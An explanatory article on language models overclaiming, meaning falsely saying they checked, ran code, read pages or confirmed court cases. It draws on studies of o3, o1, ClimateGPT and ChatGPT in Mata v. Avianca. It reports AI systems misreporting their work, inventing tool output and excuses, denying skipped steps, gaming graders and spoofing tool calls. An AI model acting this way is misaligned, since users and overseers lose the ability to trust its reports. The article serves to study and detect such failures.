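# When language models overclaim: false reports of checking and reading, and the effect of expert and verifier roles

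## What it means for a model to overclaim

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes describe what they have done, what they know or how competent they are. A model overclaims when it states more about these things than is true or than the evidence supports. Much of the research concerns verification claims, in which a model states that it has checked, run, read or confirmed something. People rely on these claims because they seldom want to redo the work themselves.

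In an invented example of overclaiming, a user gives a chatbot the numbers 8, 9, 12, 14 and 22 and asks for their mean. The chatbot answers 12, which is the middle value. The numbers add up to 65, so the mean is 13. When the user asks it to recheck, the chatbot replies, without showing any new calculation, "I have rechecked it. As a statistician, I can confirm that the mean is 12."

That reply contains three claims, and each needs its own test. "The mean is 12" is a claim about the world, which anyone can refute by redoing the arithmetic. "I have rechecked it" is a claim about the model's own actions. Redoing the arithmetic doesn't settle that one, because a model can recheck a sum and make the same mistake twice. "As a statistician" is a claim about competence, and testing it would take many statistical problems. One claim can also be true while another is false. If the chatbot had answered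 13 both times, it would have been right about the mean but might still have reported a check that never happened.

### What a model can have seen

Whether a claim has support depends on what information the model had. Its training supplies general knowledge, but no record of having looked anything up today. The conversation supplies the user's messages, any pasted documents, the model's own earlier replies and sometimes instructions from the operator that the user can't see. Everything else has to arrive through a tool call (a request by the model to run code, search or open a file). *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) explains that the model only writes the request, while the surrounding software executes it, stores a record and returns the output. The model then uses that output to write its answer.

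The same model may have tools in one product and lack them in another. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied chats from 2023 and 2024 in which people used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free web page. The page's public source code passed on the messages and a few settings and enabled no tools, so the model could not run programs or fetch pages. Some replies claimed it had done so. One user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them add up to 389. The model wrote a short Python script and then a block of "output" with two combinations. Both add up to 389, but one includes a 6 and the other a 14, neither of which was on the user's list. In another chat, the model reported that a random function had "returned the number 3", then admitted when questioned that its numbers were hypothetical. These models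 are old, but testers also reported that OpenAI's later o3 model invented actions.

### Why a log is evidence and a sentence is not

Good evidence of a check is something that would probably not exist if the check had not happened. An entry in the software's log is good evidence because the software writes it when it carries out the call. The sentence "I have rechecked it" is not good evidence, because it is a natural reply to a request to recheck whether or not the model rechecked anything.

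Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared what agents claimed to have reviewed with what they had actually read. They asked twelve models, working as agents with tools, to review sets of files. They used a lenient measure, counting a file as touched if even one line unique to it had reached the model. The agents still left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs, and in 409 of those they explicitly claimed a complete review. The researchers measured coverage from the logs and used another language model to judge what each final response claimed. They deliberately made the tasks demanding, and they warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general.

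A logged call proves that the model requested something, but not that it received it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that when a tool failed, agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt. This happened mostly when the tool's response did not flag the failure; agents that received an explicit failure message reported it honestly. The contents of a logged call matter too. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to email the staff handbook to a new employee. The email mentioned an attachment, but the tool call did not include one.

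The model must also be unable to forge entries in the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, of an incident in which agents broke into the company Hugging Face's systems. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of spoofed tool calls. Basu proposes that the software sign every record with a secret key that the model never receives, so it cannot produce a valid record of a call that did not occur. Basu tested the system on errors planted in simulated responses, so its detection rates in ordinary use are uncertain, but the protection against forged records doesn't depend on those rates.

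### Checks that leave no record

A model can calculate the mean of five numbers without a tool, so a recalculation may not appear in the tool log. Many current models write out their working before the answer, in a chain of thought that the product may hide from the user. The model also performs a great deal of internal computation for every word it writes. It could recalculate the mean in either place. If the log is empty, "I ran the script" and "I opened the file" are false, but "I rechecked the sum" may still be true.

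Showing the user the chain of thought would help only in part. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), models may make a mistake in their written reasoning and correct it internally without writing the correction down. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, also says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that the written reasoning isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model.

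Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) provides some direct evidence from attempts to follow the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had got the correct answer, 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That explanation was wrong, even though the question gave the model no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic separately. On a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation when the researchers found no internal trace of one. This is weaker evidence than an empty log, because their method captures only a fraction of the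 model's computation, even on short prompts.

Nobody outside the invented chatbot can prove that its claim "I have rechecked it" is false. The second wrong answer is some evidence against the claim, since a competent recalculation would have given 13. The user would do better to ask for the calculation itself, "65 divided by 5", which they can test without knowing what happened inside the model.

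### Wrong, lucky or contradicted

An error is a false claim. An unsupported claim is one that the evidence available to the model does not establish, and it may happen to be true. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, built an experiment that separates the two. The model saw a table of five candidates and had to report either which one qualified or that the table did not establish an answer. One relevant entry was missing. The instructions explained that missing meant unknown, and the model could look up the value with a single permitted tool call. A separate program tried every possible value for the missing entry. If the correct answer depended on that value, any definite answer given without the call was unsupported, even if it turned out to be correct.

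In 64 such cases, Qwen3-32B gave 21 unsupported definite answers. Ten were wrong and eleven were right by accident, so a grader who checked only for correctness would have passed those eleven.

Bronder then collected 33 unsupported answers from a larger run of 512 responses and replayed each from the point where it had occurred. The model withdrew all 33 when the tool's reply contained evidence against the answer, and none when the reply had the same form and length but carried no information. This applies only by analogy to a user who types "recheck", because Bronder's extra turn was an empty tool response, not a request from a person. The tables were artificial, and a second model, Gemma 4, made the tool call every time and never produced the failure.

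In other cases, the model has grounds to know that its statement is false. When an agent falsely claims to have read every file, its context includes a record of its tool calls that contradicts the claim. Smyth and colleagues use "overclaims" only for cases like this, where evidence in the agent's own context contradicts the action or level of completion it reports. Their definition doesn't require inferring intent. It is narrower than the ordinary sense of the word because it excludes claims about competence and claims that nothing on record contradicts.

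### Why "lying" is disputed

Under the definitions used in two papers, calling the contradicted statement a lie assumes that the model has something like beliefs and intentions. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, stays close to the usual philosophical definition of lying as stating something one believes to be false, with the intention that the listener accept it. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) likewise requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false.

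Other researchers try to avoid assuming that models have beliefs. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts output as deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model from its training data or context, and if misleading the recipient would help fulfil the model's instructions. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) also takes no position on beliefs and looks for observable behaviour that could mislead. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) cautions that phrases such as "the model intends to deceive the user" could mislead readers.

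MASK defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. This is a reasonable response to the objection that researchers can't know what a model believes. The definition works fairly well for facts such as dates or capital cities, but much less well for claims such as "I have rechecked it". Asking the model neutrally whether it rechecked produces only another report of the same kind, and the addition example suggests that such reports can be wrong even without pressure. A later confession doesn't settle what the model "believed" earlier either, because models also tend to go along with a user's suspicions. "Overclaiming" is the safer word for these cases because it describes how a statement compares with the evidence and leaves the question of intent open.

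### Roles, confidence and calibration

In the invented exchange, the chatbot volunteered that it was a statistician, but often a user or developer assigns the role. A role prompt is an instruction that gives the model an identity or function, such as "you are an expert physicist" or "you are the verifier". The persona is the character the model presents, either in response to a role prompt or by default. A role prompt adds words to the conversation but no training, data or tools, so telling a model that it is the verifier does not by itself cause it to verify anything. The words may still affect how the model uses its abilities or how sure it sounds, and only experiments can show which.

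Those experiments need a measure of sureness. Stated confidence is the degree of certainty that a model expresses in words or numbers, for instance "I am 90 per cent sure". Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right: of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 90 per cent, about nine in ten are correct. A common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps so that larger groups count for more:

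ECE = Σ (n_b/N)·|accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, accuracy_b is the share of answers in that group that are correct, and confidence_b is the group's average stated confidence. Suppose a model gives ten answers, six at 90 per cent confidence and four at 60 per cent.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
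|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. The model was overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second, but the formula uses only the size of each gap. Overall, the model's average confidence was 78 per cent and its accuracy was 60 per cent, so it was overconfident by 18 points.

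Suppose a role prompt leaves all ten answers unchanged but makes the model state 90 per cent confidence in each. The answers then form a single group with an accuracy of 0.60 and a confidence of 0.90, so the ECE is again 0.30. But average confidence now exceeds accuracy by 30 points, up from 18. Researchers who looked only at the ECE would miss this change, so to test whether roles make models overconfident, they also have to report accuracy and average confidence.

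## OpenAI's o3 says it ran code on a laptop

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. OpenAI had let Transluce test an early version of o3, a reasoning model, meaning it writes a chain of thought before it replies. This version had no code tool, but it often told users that it had run programs. In 71 conversations it claimed to have a laptop for running code. In one of them, it said it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and then copied the numbers into its answer.

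### A prime number divisible by three

One conversation began with a request for a random prime number. Finding a large prime usually takes a program that tests random numbers until one passes. o3 gave a long number and said it was prime. When the user challenged this, o3 replied that it had overwhelming statistical evidence. When the user pressed further, o3 claimed to have checked the number with SymPy, a mathematics library for Python, and printed the program's supposed output, including running times.

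The number was divisible by 3. o3 blamed a typing error instead of admitting that it had never run any code. It then claimed that it had generated a real prime but lost it through a clipboard fault, and that it could not provide the original because it had already closed the Python interpreter. In other conversations, o3 admitted after repeated questions that it could not run code.

In each excuse, o3 conceded that the number was wrong but still claimed to have run code. A real primality test would immediately catch a factor of 3, so this number never passed one. But o3 could still have tested a different number and mistyped it, and once an interpreter is closed, there is nothing left to inspect. Transluce could refute the story only because it knew that the model had no tool for running code. Someone using an ordinary chat window often doesn't know which tools the model has.

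### How Transluce gathered its cases

Human testers noticed the behaviour first. To collect more examples automatically, Transluce instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take the place of the human user and elicit the behaviour. A Claude model then graded the transcripts for false claims to have used a code tool. Transluce collected between 400 and 2,000 conversations for each setting it compared. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, also made such claims. As a group, the reasoning models made them more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer without a private chain of thought.

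These figures don't measure how often o3 misled ordinary users. The investigator was looking for the behaviour and could keep pushing until it appeared. It also asked o3 to do work that needs a computer when o3 had none, whereas the public version in ChatGPT could run Python. The grader was a language model and could make mistakes. The comparison between models is more reliable than any single rate, although an investigator may be better at provoking the behaviour in some models than in others.

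The released model did invent actions, though. *o3 Is a Lying Liar* (Mowshowitz, 2025) collected complaints from early users. One was looking for somewhere to eat oatmeal, and o3 claimed to have made several phone calls to a café within eight seconds. Another asked for the sources behind a statistic about scholarships, and o3 cited private chats and in-person question sessions. A third found that o3 had added to his draft email a claim that he had done something he hadn't. A researcher at OpenAI replied, "We are working on it!" These are anecdotes, and people with a complaint are more likely to post. They do show that a working Python tool doesn't stop the model from inventing actions, since no tool in ChatGPT could have made the phone calls.

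### Invented runs in environmental science

When a model writes a program and also reports its output, a researcher can run the program and compare the two. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) had the data for this comparison in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. They gave language models 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. Under their code protocol, the model returned a Python function, and the researchers' software ran it and graded the number it produced. The model saw only an error message if the program failed, and otherwise nothing from the run, so it had to invent any output it described. Under a second protocol, the model worked in prose and no code was run.

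ClimateGPT-70B, a model specialised in climate questions, wrote a correct program for one problem. It then added what looked like a session with a grading tool, in which the program returned 1,500,000. No such tool existed, and the program actually returns the correct answer, 0.000005. On another problem, the model printed two "checks" that both gave 0.05. Its program and the formula in the second check both return 0.2333, and the correct answer is 1.29.

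Qwen-3.6-27B came much closer. It listed nine outputs and said that the code produces them, but they differ from the real output at the seventh digit. Running the same program would not produce that difference. The model had probably estimated the numbers and then presented them as the result of a run.

Ran and colleagues searched the stored answers of eight model configurations for wording that claimed a completed run. The search flagged 26 responses, and two experts confirmed that ten were fabricated, eight from the two sizes of ClimateGPT and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. Each configuration answered 436 problems three times under each of two protocols, so the ten came from about 21,000 answers. The true number may be higher, because the search would miss claims with unexpected wording and did not cover the models' reasoning. The prompts also did not press the models to explain how they got their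 answers, whereas Transluce's investigator did.

The search found no invented runs in the strongest models, but these models did sometimes misdescribe their methods. One problem, about how far downwind people could smell a chemical from a chimney, required a set of coefficients named after Turner. In 23 responses the model used formulas named after Briggs instead, and in 21 of those it called them Turner's. Ran and colleagues treat this as a misreport that makes the answer look compliant. It could also be a mix-up between two similar sets of formulas, so it is weaker evidence of overclaiming than an imaginary grading tool.

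Both protocols opened with the role prompt "You are an expert in atmospheric science". The audit had no comparison group without this role, so it can't show whether the role encouraged the invented runs. The researchers also tested four models with the prompt "You are a Python code generator", which forbade reasoning in prose before writing the code and worded some of the rules differently. Accuracy changed little for three of the models. The smallest, Qwen-3.5-9B, fell from 63.4 to 52.7 per cent, largely because it left out default values that the function needed to run. The experiment can't show whether the persona, the ban on reasoning or the wording caused the drop. It compared accuracy, not fabrication, so it has no bearing on whether an expert role makes a model invent actions.

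### What might teach a model to invent actions

Transluce suggested several possible causes in how developers train and run these models, but could not test them directly because it had no access to OpenAI's training process. Cases from other models can at least show which of these causes are not necessary for the behaviour.

One possible cause is training that rewards only correct final answers. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to a good score. If the score depends only on the answer, a lucky guess gets the same score as a sound calculation.

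Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar argument about false statements of fact. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right expects p points from a guess and zero from admitting ignorance, so it should guess however small p is. A penalty for errors changes the sum. If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess is worth

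p − c(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, guessing pays only if the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. A few additional tests of hallucination would not be enough, they argue, while most of the others still reward bluffing.

The same paper explains why models make false statements even before this stage. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Suppose that V is the set of valid statements it might produce and E is the set of plausible errors. One can use the model to sort valid statements from random errors, by checking whether it gives each statement a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

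generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration that they expect to be small after pretraining. Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern, so a model can't sort the ones it hasn't learned. There are also 364 wrong dates for every right one, which makes |V|/|E| tiny. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, but only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

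*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that don't exist, also links hallucination to training that encourages models to answer when uncertain, though it cites Kalai and colleagues for the link. It adds that models fabricate most about subjects that are rare in their training data.

This argument accounts well for o3's untested number. It accounts less well for the story about SymPy, because a grader that looks only at the final answer gives the same score with or without the story. Transluce suggested that writing out imaginary program output may help a model solve some training problems, and that the habit could then spread to problems where it doesn't help. Answer-only grading does let such output through. In an older multiple-choice benchmark, Ran and colleagues found a model narrating the output of a program. The program contained a reversed formula and would have produced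 something else, but the narrated numbers matched the correct option, so the model received full marks.

Another possible explanation is that the model tends to agree with the user. "Which program did you use to check this?" presupposes that there was a program, and a model that tends to accept users' assumptions will name one. This may well have kept the conversation about the prime going, but it can't explain ClimateGPT's grading session, which nobody had asked about.

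A model may also make such claims because it was trained with tools it no longer has. o3 was trained with a Python tool, but Transluce tested it without one, so it might have kept writing as if the tool were there. But ordinary text could teach the same habit. ClimateGPT's invented sessions look like the examples in Python tutorials, where the author types a command and shows the result underneath. A programmer who writes "I ran this and got 12" has usually run the code, but a model that learns to write the same sentence may do so without running anything.

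Transluce's remaining suggestion about reasoning models is that o3 makes excuses because the software drops its private reasoning from the conversation after each turn. When a user later asks how o3 found its prime, the conversation contains the number but not the reasoning that led to it, so o3 constructs a plausible account. This explains the excuses well, but it doesn't explain a false claim that appears in the same reply as the answer. It also doesn't explain the invented runs in the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chats that O'Brien and colleagues examined, since those models had no private reasoning to lose. Nor does missing reasoning force a model to invent an account, since it could reply that it has no record of how it got the number. Transluce's explanation would gain support if the excuses became rarer when the software kept the earlier reasoning in the conversation.

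Answer-only grading doesn't reward a story about running code, but the people and models that grade replies during training might. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a reward model (a model trained to predict their ratings) inherits the preference. A rater who sees only the reply can't tell whether a program ran, so "I checked this with SymPy" may earn credit for care at little risk. The argument that some models deliberately deceive their users also starts from this possibility.

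### Deception or improvisation

Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini to carry out a short factoring program exactly as written on the number 6,340,427, and then to report whether it had skipped any steps. The number is 1,861 × 3,407, so an exact run would try each divisor from 2 up to 1,861. A comment in the code wrongly implied that the number was prime. In their main example, the summary of the model's reasoning appears to show it making a few rough checks, recognising that it had skipped steps, and deciding to tell the user the opposite. They say they chose this example because it was so blatant. With the same prompt, the model often reported that it had skipped nothing, and it consistently failed to find the factors.

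They trace the behaviour to deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI used to train these models. In the first stage, the model learns from examples of reasoning about OpenAI's written rules. In the second, it is trained by reinforcement learning, and a reward model scores its replies without seeing the chain of thought. A model that has taken a shortcut can start again, admit the shortcut or claim to have done as asked. If the answer looks right, the reward model cannot detect the false claim and may score that reply highest.

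Halstead and Westover compared o1 with o1-preview because, they say, OpenAI had left the second stage out of o1-preview's training. They requested 30 replies from each model to each of five versions of the factoring prompt, then counted how many admitted to skipping steps and how many falsely claimed to have followed the instructions. The "neither" column includes replies that gave only a number and requests that failed.

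| Version of the prompt | o1-preview: admitted / false claim / neither | o1: admitted / false claim / neither |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the number itself as the expected output; asks whether the model tried every number | 19 / 3 / 9 | 0 / 9 / 21 |
| Same, but only up to the square root | 19 / 9 / 2 | 0 / 30 / 0 |
| Comment implies a prime; asks about skipped steps | 11 / 12 / 7 | 1 / 26 / 3 |
| No hint; asks about skipped steps | 3 / 15 / 12 | 0 / 30 / 0 |
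| No hint; asks for answer and assessment separately | 8 / 22 / 0 | 2 / 28 / 0 |

The false claims in the post's table add up to about 40 per cent of the results for o1-preview and 82 per cent for o1. The post's text gives 6.7 and 27 per cent, which do not match the table. The gap appears with every version of the prompt, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model's blindness because, as Halstead and Westover concede, o1's training may have differed from o1-preview's in other ways too.

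One of their supporting observations also looks weak. When they removed the misleading comment from the o3-mini prompt, the model made fewer false claims about an exhaustive search. They took this to mean that a model lies more readily when it is confident of its answer. But o1-preview and o1 both made slightly more false claims without the comment (third and fourth rows).

Halstead and Westover also consider a more innocent explanation. Asking a chatbot to try some 2,500 divisors by hand is so odd that the model may treat the request as an invitation to pretend. They still want a model to object openly to such a request.

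A commenter under Mowshowitz's post suggests instead that o3 produces many of its inventions by improvising a human character from limited information and filling in the details as it goes. o3 had told this person that it spent "a weekend" or "an afternoon" reading some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. The commenter doubts that this was a lie, since nobody would believe it and o3 had nothing to gain if anyone did, but a human given the same task could have said it truthfully. Similarly, a person who helps with mathematics might well own a laptop and mistype a number. The commenter allows that phone calls and laptops are harder cases, because a user who believed in them might be more satisfied with the answer.

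Another commenter supports the idea with an experiment on Claude. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of the model on invented documents that described certain biases in AI systems, then found an internal feature that represented those biases. The feature became active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, but in only one of the same prompts without that format. Training can evidently attach a trait to the assistant character in particular, but the experiment doesn't show that o3's assistant character includes owning a laptop.

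A third commenter rejects the improvisation account and argues that o3 would make exactly these claims, including the weekend of reading, if it had learned to exploit language models that grade its work against a list of criteria. The commenter also points out that o3 openly cheated in METR's tests. That makes exploitation during training more plausible in general, but it doesn't explain why a grader would reward a claim as unbelievable as the weekend of reading.

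Neither improvisation nor deception explains all the cases. The weekend of reading looks like improvisation, and so does ClimateGPT's grading session, which contradicted a correct program and made the answer look worse. The o3-mini example looks more like deception, because the reasoning seems to acknowledge the skipped steps before the reply denies them. But the only evidence for this is a summary of a chain of thought, which may not be faithful. The clipboard story fits either explanation, since someone might tell it after really losing a number or to cover up a lie.

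Developers have since begun to test for false reports of this kind, and experiments could further distinguish the two explanations. If o3 is imitating a human, telling it at the start of the chat that it is a program with no laptop and no code tool should remove most of its false claims of having run code. If it has learned to exploit graders who can't see what it did, training it with graders who can read the tool log should help more than that reminder.

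## Claims to have read or confirmed a source

Models also claim to have looked at things outside the conversation, such as court decisions, web pages and X-rays. A user can often test such a claim by going to the same source, even without knowing which tools the model has. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit that became notorious in 2023, the sources did not exist.

### The false confirmation in *Mata v. Avianca*

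Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because it had missed the time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's legal database gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT. He had never used it and thought it was a "super search engine".

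The judge, Castel (2023), describes Schwartz's prompts to ChatGPT in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue his position. It agreed with him and made general remarks on the law, but named no cases. He then told it to "provide case law" and "show me specific holdings", and later asked for more. ChatGPT responded with summaries and excerpts of court decisions. Six of the decisions Schwartz cited in his 1 March 2023 filing did not exist.

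One of the six was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The text Schwartz later gave the court begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese. It then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight, and it breaks off without a conclusion.

At some point Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and it said yes. He then asked for its source, according to a news report on TheNigeriaLawyer. ChatGPT apologised for the confusion and wrote that, "upon double-checking", it had found that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, copied this reply from the screenshots in the court file. When Schwartz asked whether the other cases were fake, ChatGPT said they were real too.

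Inventing a case and claiming to have confirmed it are separate failures. When ChatGPT wrote *Varghese*, it made a false statement about the world, and the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe may be enough to explain it. When it wrote "upon double-checking", it claimed to have verified the case, and searching Westlaw, unlike rechecking a sum, requires a tool. Willison, a software developer, wrote that ChatGPT could not double-check. He suspects that it had learned the phrase from the many conversations in which someone asks "are you sure?" and hears "yes, I double-checked". Even if he was wrong about ChatGPT's abilities, it could not have found the case, because the case did not exist.

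The record doesn't establish that ChatGPT's false confirmation got the fake cases into court. On 25 May Schwartz submitted the screenshots with a statement suggesting that ChatGPT's assurances had misled him. On 6 June he said instead that he had asked about *Varghese* only after the court's order of 4 May, two months after his filing. He said he already suspected by then that the case was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith and imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, the colleague who had signed the filings, and their firm.

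Each time Schwartz asked, looking up the citation would have been a better test. A citation to a published decision gives its location, so "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the Federal Reporter. That page belongs to a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*. Avianca's lawyers searched for *Varghese* by name, by citation and by the docket number on its first page, and found no such case. Schwartz also looked for it without success, and told the court he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access.

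A more cautious answer can also imply a check that never happened. On 27 May Willison asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a complete summary of *Varghese*. It sometimes wrote a realistic fake and sometimes apologised that it "couldn't find any information" about the case. The apology is far better for the user, but "couldn't find" implies a search, which a model with no search tool has not done.

### How often models invent citations

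The problem has spread since then. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson reports more than 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations, some from lawyers and others from people representing themselves. In a controlled test, the Princeton researchers also gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the models behind the free version of ChatGPT, then checked the more than 8,000 citations against Westlaw and the free database CourtListener.

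The early GPT-4o models did much better than the GPT-3.5 models, but GPT-5.1 then did worse by a statistically significant margin, hallucinating 6.57 per cent of its citations. OpenAI has since released newer models, and paid versions may do better.

One fake citation is enough to get a lawyer into trouble, so the risk for a whole document matters more than the risk for each citation. If each model answered each prompt once, the drafts contained about ten citations on average. If every citation independently had a 6.57 per cent chance of being fake, the chance of at least one fake among ten would be

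1 − (1 − 0.0657)^10 ≈ 0.49

or about one draft in two. The share would be lower if the fakes tend to cluster in the same drafts. It would be higher for drafts with more citations, and Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document and choose less familiar ones, which take longer to check.

The 6.57 per cent is a rate of invention. It doesn't measure how often a model would tell a user who asked that its fake case was real, as ChatGPT told Schwartz.

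Liu and colleagues tested how well models can check citations when they have search tools. They took excerpts from real appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers commonly used language models, and planted errors in them. The full test set has 1,300 excerpts. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search legal databases and the web, caught 82.8 per cent of the errors, nearly 20 percentage points more than without those tools. Its success depended heavily on the kind of error.

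| Planted error | Share that GPT-5 caught with search |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case is real but does not support the point | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not exact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

*Varghese* itself contains most of these errors. It cites cases that don't exist and attributes a quotation to a real Supreme Court decision that doesn't contain it. It also relies on *In re Rimstat*, a real decision about penalties for lawyers' misconduct, not about pausing time limits during a bankruptcy.

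The figure for page numbers is low because free databases often leave out the official page numbering. A user who reads only "I have verified all the citations" would not learn that the model had no way to check most of the page numbers. The table doesn't show how often GPT-5 objected to a sound citation, although GPT-5 did find more than ten real slips that the briefs' human authors had missed. The useful output of such a check is a link the user can open for each decision.

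### Links that the model could not open

A false claim to have read a web page is harder to notice than a fake case, because the page exists and the user has often supplied the link to avoid reading it themselves. O'Brien and colleagues found several such claims in their programming chats, where the model had no tools.

The researchers began with 11,429 English conversations containing Python code. Two language models in turn flagged conversations in which the user seemed to expect an ability that the chatbot lacked, and a third model applied the final definitions. One of the researchers then read every flagged conversation. Removing duplicates and conversations in other languages left 754, of which 450 showed at least one of eight mistaken expectations. By far the most common expectation, that the chatbot could access the internet, appeared in 221 conversations.

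In a trial, three of the researchers independently labelled the users' expectations in 30 conversations. After they discussed their differences and revised one definition, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The counts are minimums, because the models may have failed to flag relevant conversations. Some users may also have known the chatbot's limits and been testing them.

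These labels describe what the users expected. O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish five kinds of chatbot response: refusing, answering with a caveat, doing a different task, attempting the task without mentioning any limitation, and "fabricate compliance", which means replying as if the chatbot had done something it could not do. They give examples of the last kind but did not count how often it occurred, so the study gives no rate for false claims of reading.

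One user asked the chatbot to look at a page of software documentation. The chatbot offered "key points from the linked website", but they described a different method from the one on the page. In another conversation, the chatbot claimed to have reviewed a file from a speech program on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and concluded that the program produces audio in WAV format. A third user asked the chatbot to test its code if it could, and it said it had done so on another website.

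Some users spotted the chatbot's errors because they knew the source. When its summary of a linked article got the topic wrong, one user asked what it was talking about and gave the article's real title. Another user asked how it was using their GitHub link. It admitted only that consulting the link "was not necessary", so it was unclear whether it had ever opened the page.

An accurate answer doesn't prove that the model opened the link either. One user asked a chatbot for a program to analyse the well-known Titanic passenger dataset, and it named the columns correctly. It had probably seen many programs for that dataset in training. Given a link to an obscure weather dataset, it wrote code that used columns called "Month", "Day" and "Hour", which did not exist. When the program failed, it told the user to check that the columns were there, without admitting that it had guessed their names.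 A better test of whether a model has read a source is to ask about a detail that is hard to guess and unlikely to appear anywhere else.

The chatbot also refused less often when it could fake the result in words. O'Brien and colleagues searched its replies for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access". They found at least one in 62.9 per cent of conversations where the user wanted a picture or another non-text result, but in only 25.3 per cent of those where the user expected internet access. Not all of the other 74.7 per cent were fabrications, because many contained caveats or generic code and the search will have missed some refusals. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers left out requests for pictures where the user seemed happy to accept a program that would draw one.

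The users' later behaviour fits the idea that people can easily spot a failed picture but not an unread page. The researchers treated each internet address as one user. Of the 144 users who had expected internet access, 26 did so again in another conversation, while none of the 62 who had asked for pictures or similar output asked for them again. Those 62 may have learned from the failure, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that they may also have given up on the chatbot and gone elsewhere, while users who received a convincing summary had a reason to come back.

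In *Diabolus Ex Machina*, Guinzburg (2025) published what she calls unedited screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to mention in a letter to a literary agent. According to a blogger who reposted the exchange, ChatGPT quoted lines she had not written and seemed to open links that did not work, until it became obvious that it was not reading the essays. This is a second-hand summary of one person's experience, but it suggests two tests. Authors can ask a model about their own work and check for invented quotations, which they can recognise at once. Anyone can also give a model a dead link, and if the model then discusses the page, it did not read the page through that link.

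### Images that nobody supplied

Many current models also accept images, so they can make the same kind of claim about a picture. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, 2026) examines how models respond when the prompt implies that there is an image but none is provided. Leading models readily described the missing image in detail and wrote out elaborate reasoning about it. For medical questions, the findings they invented leaned towards disease.

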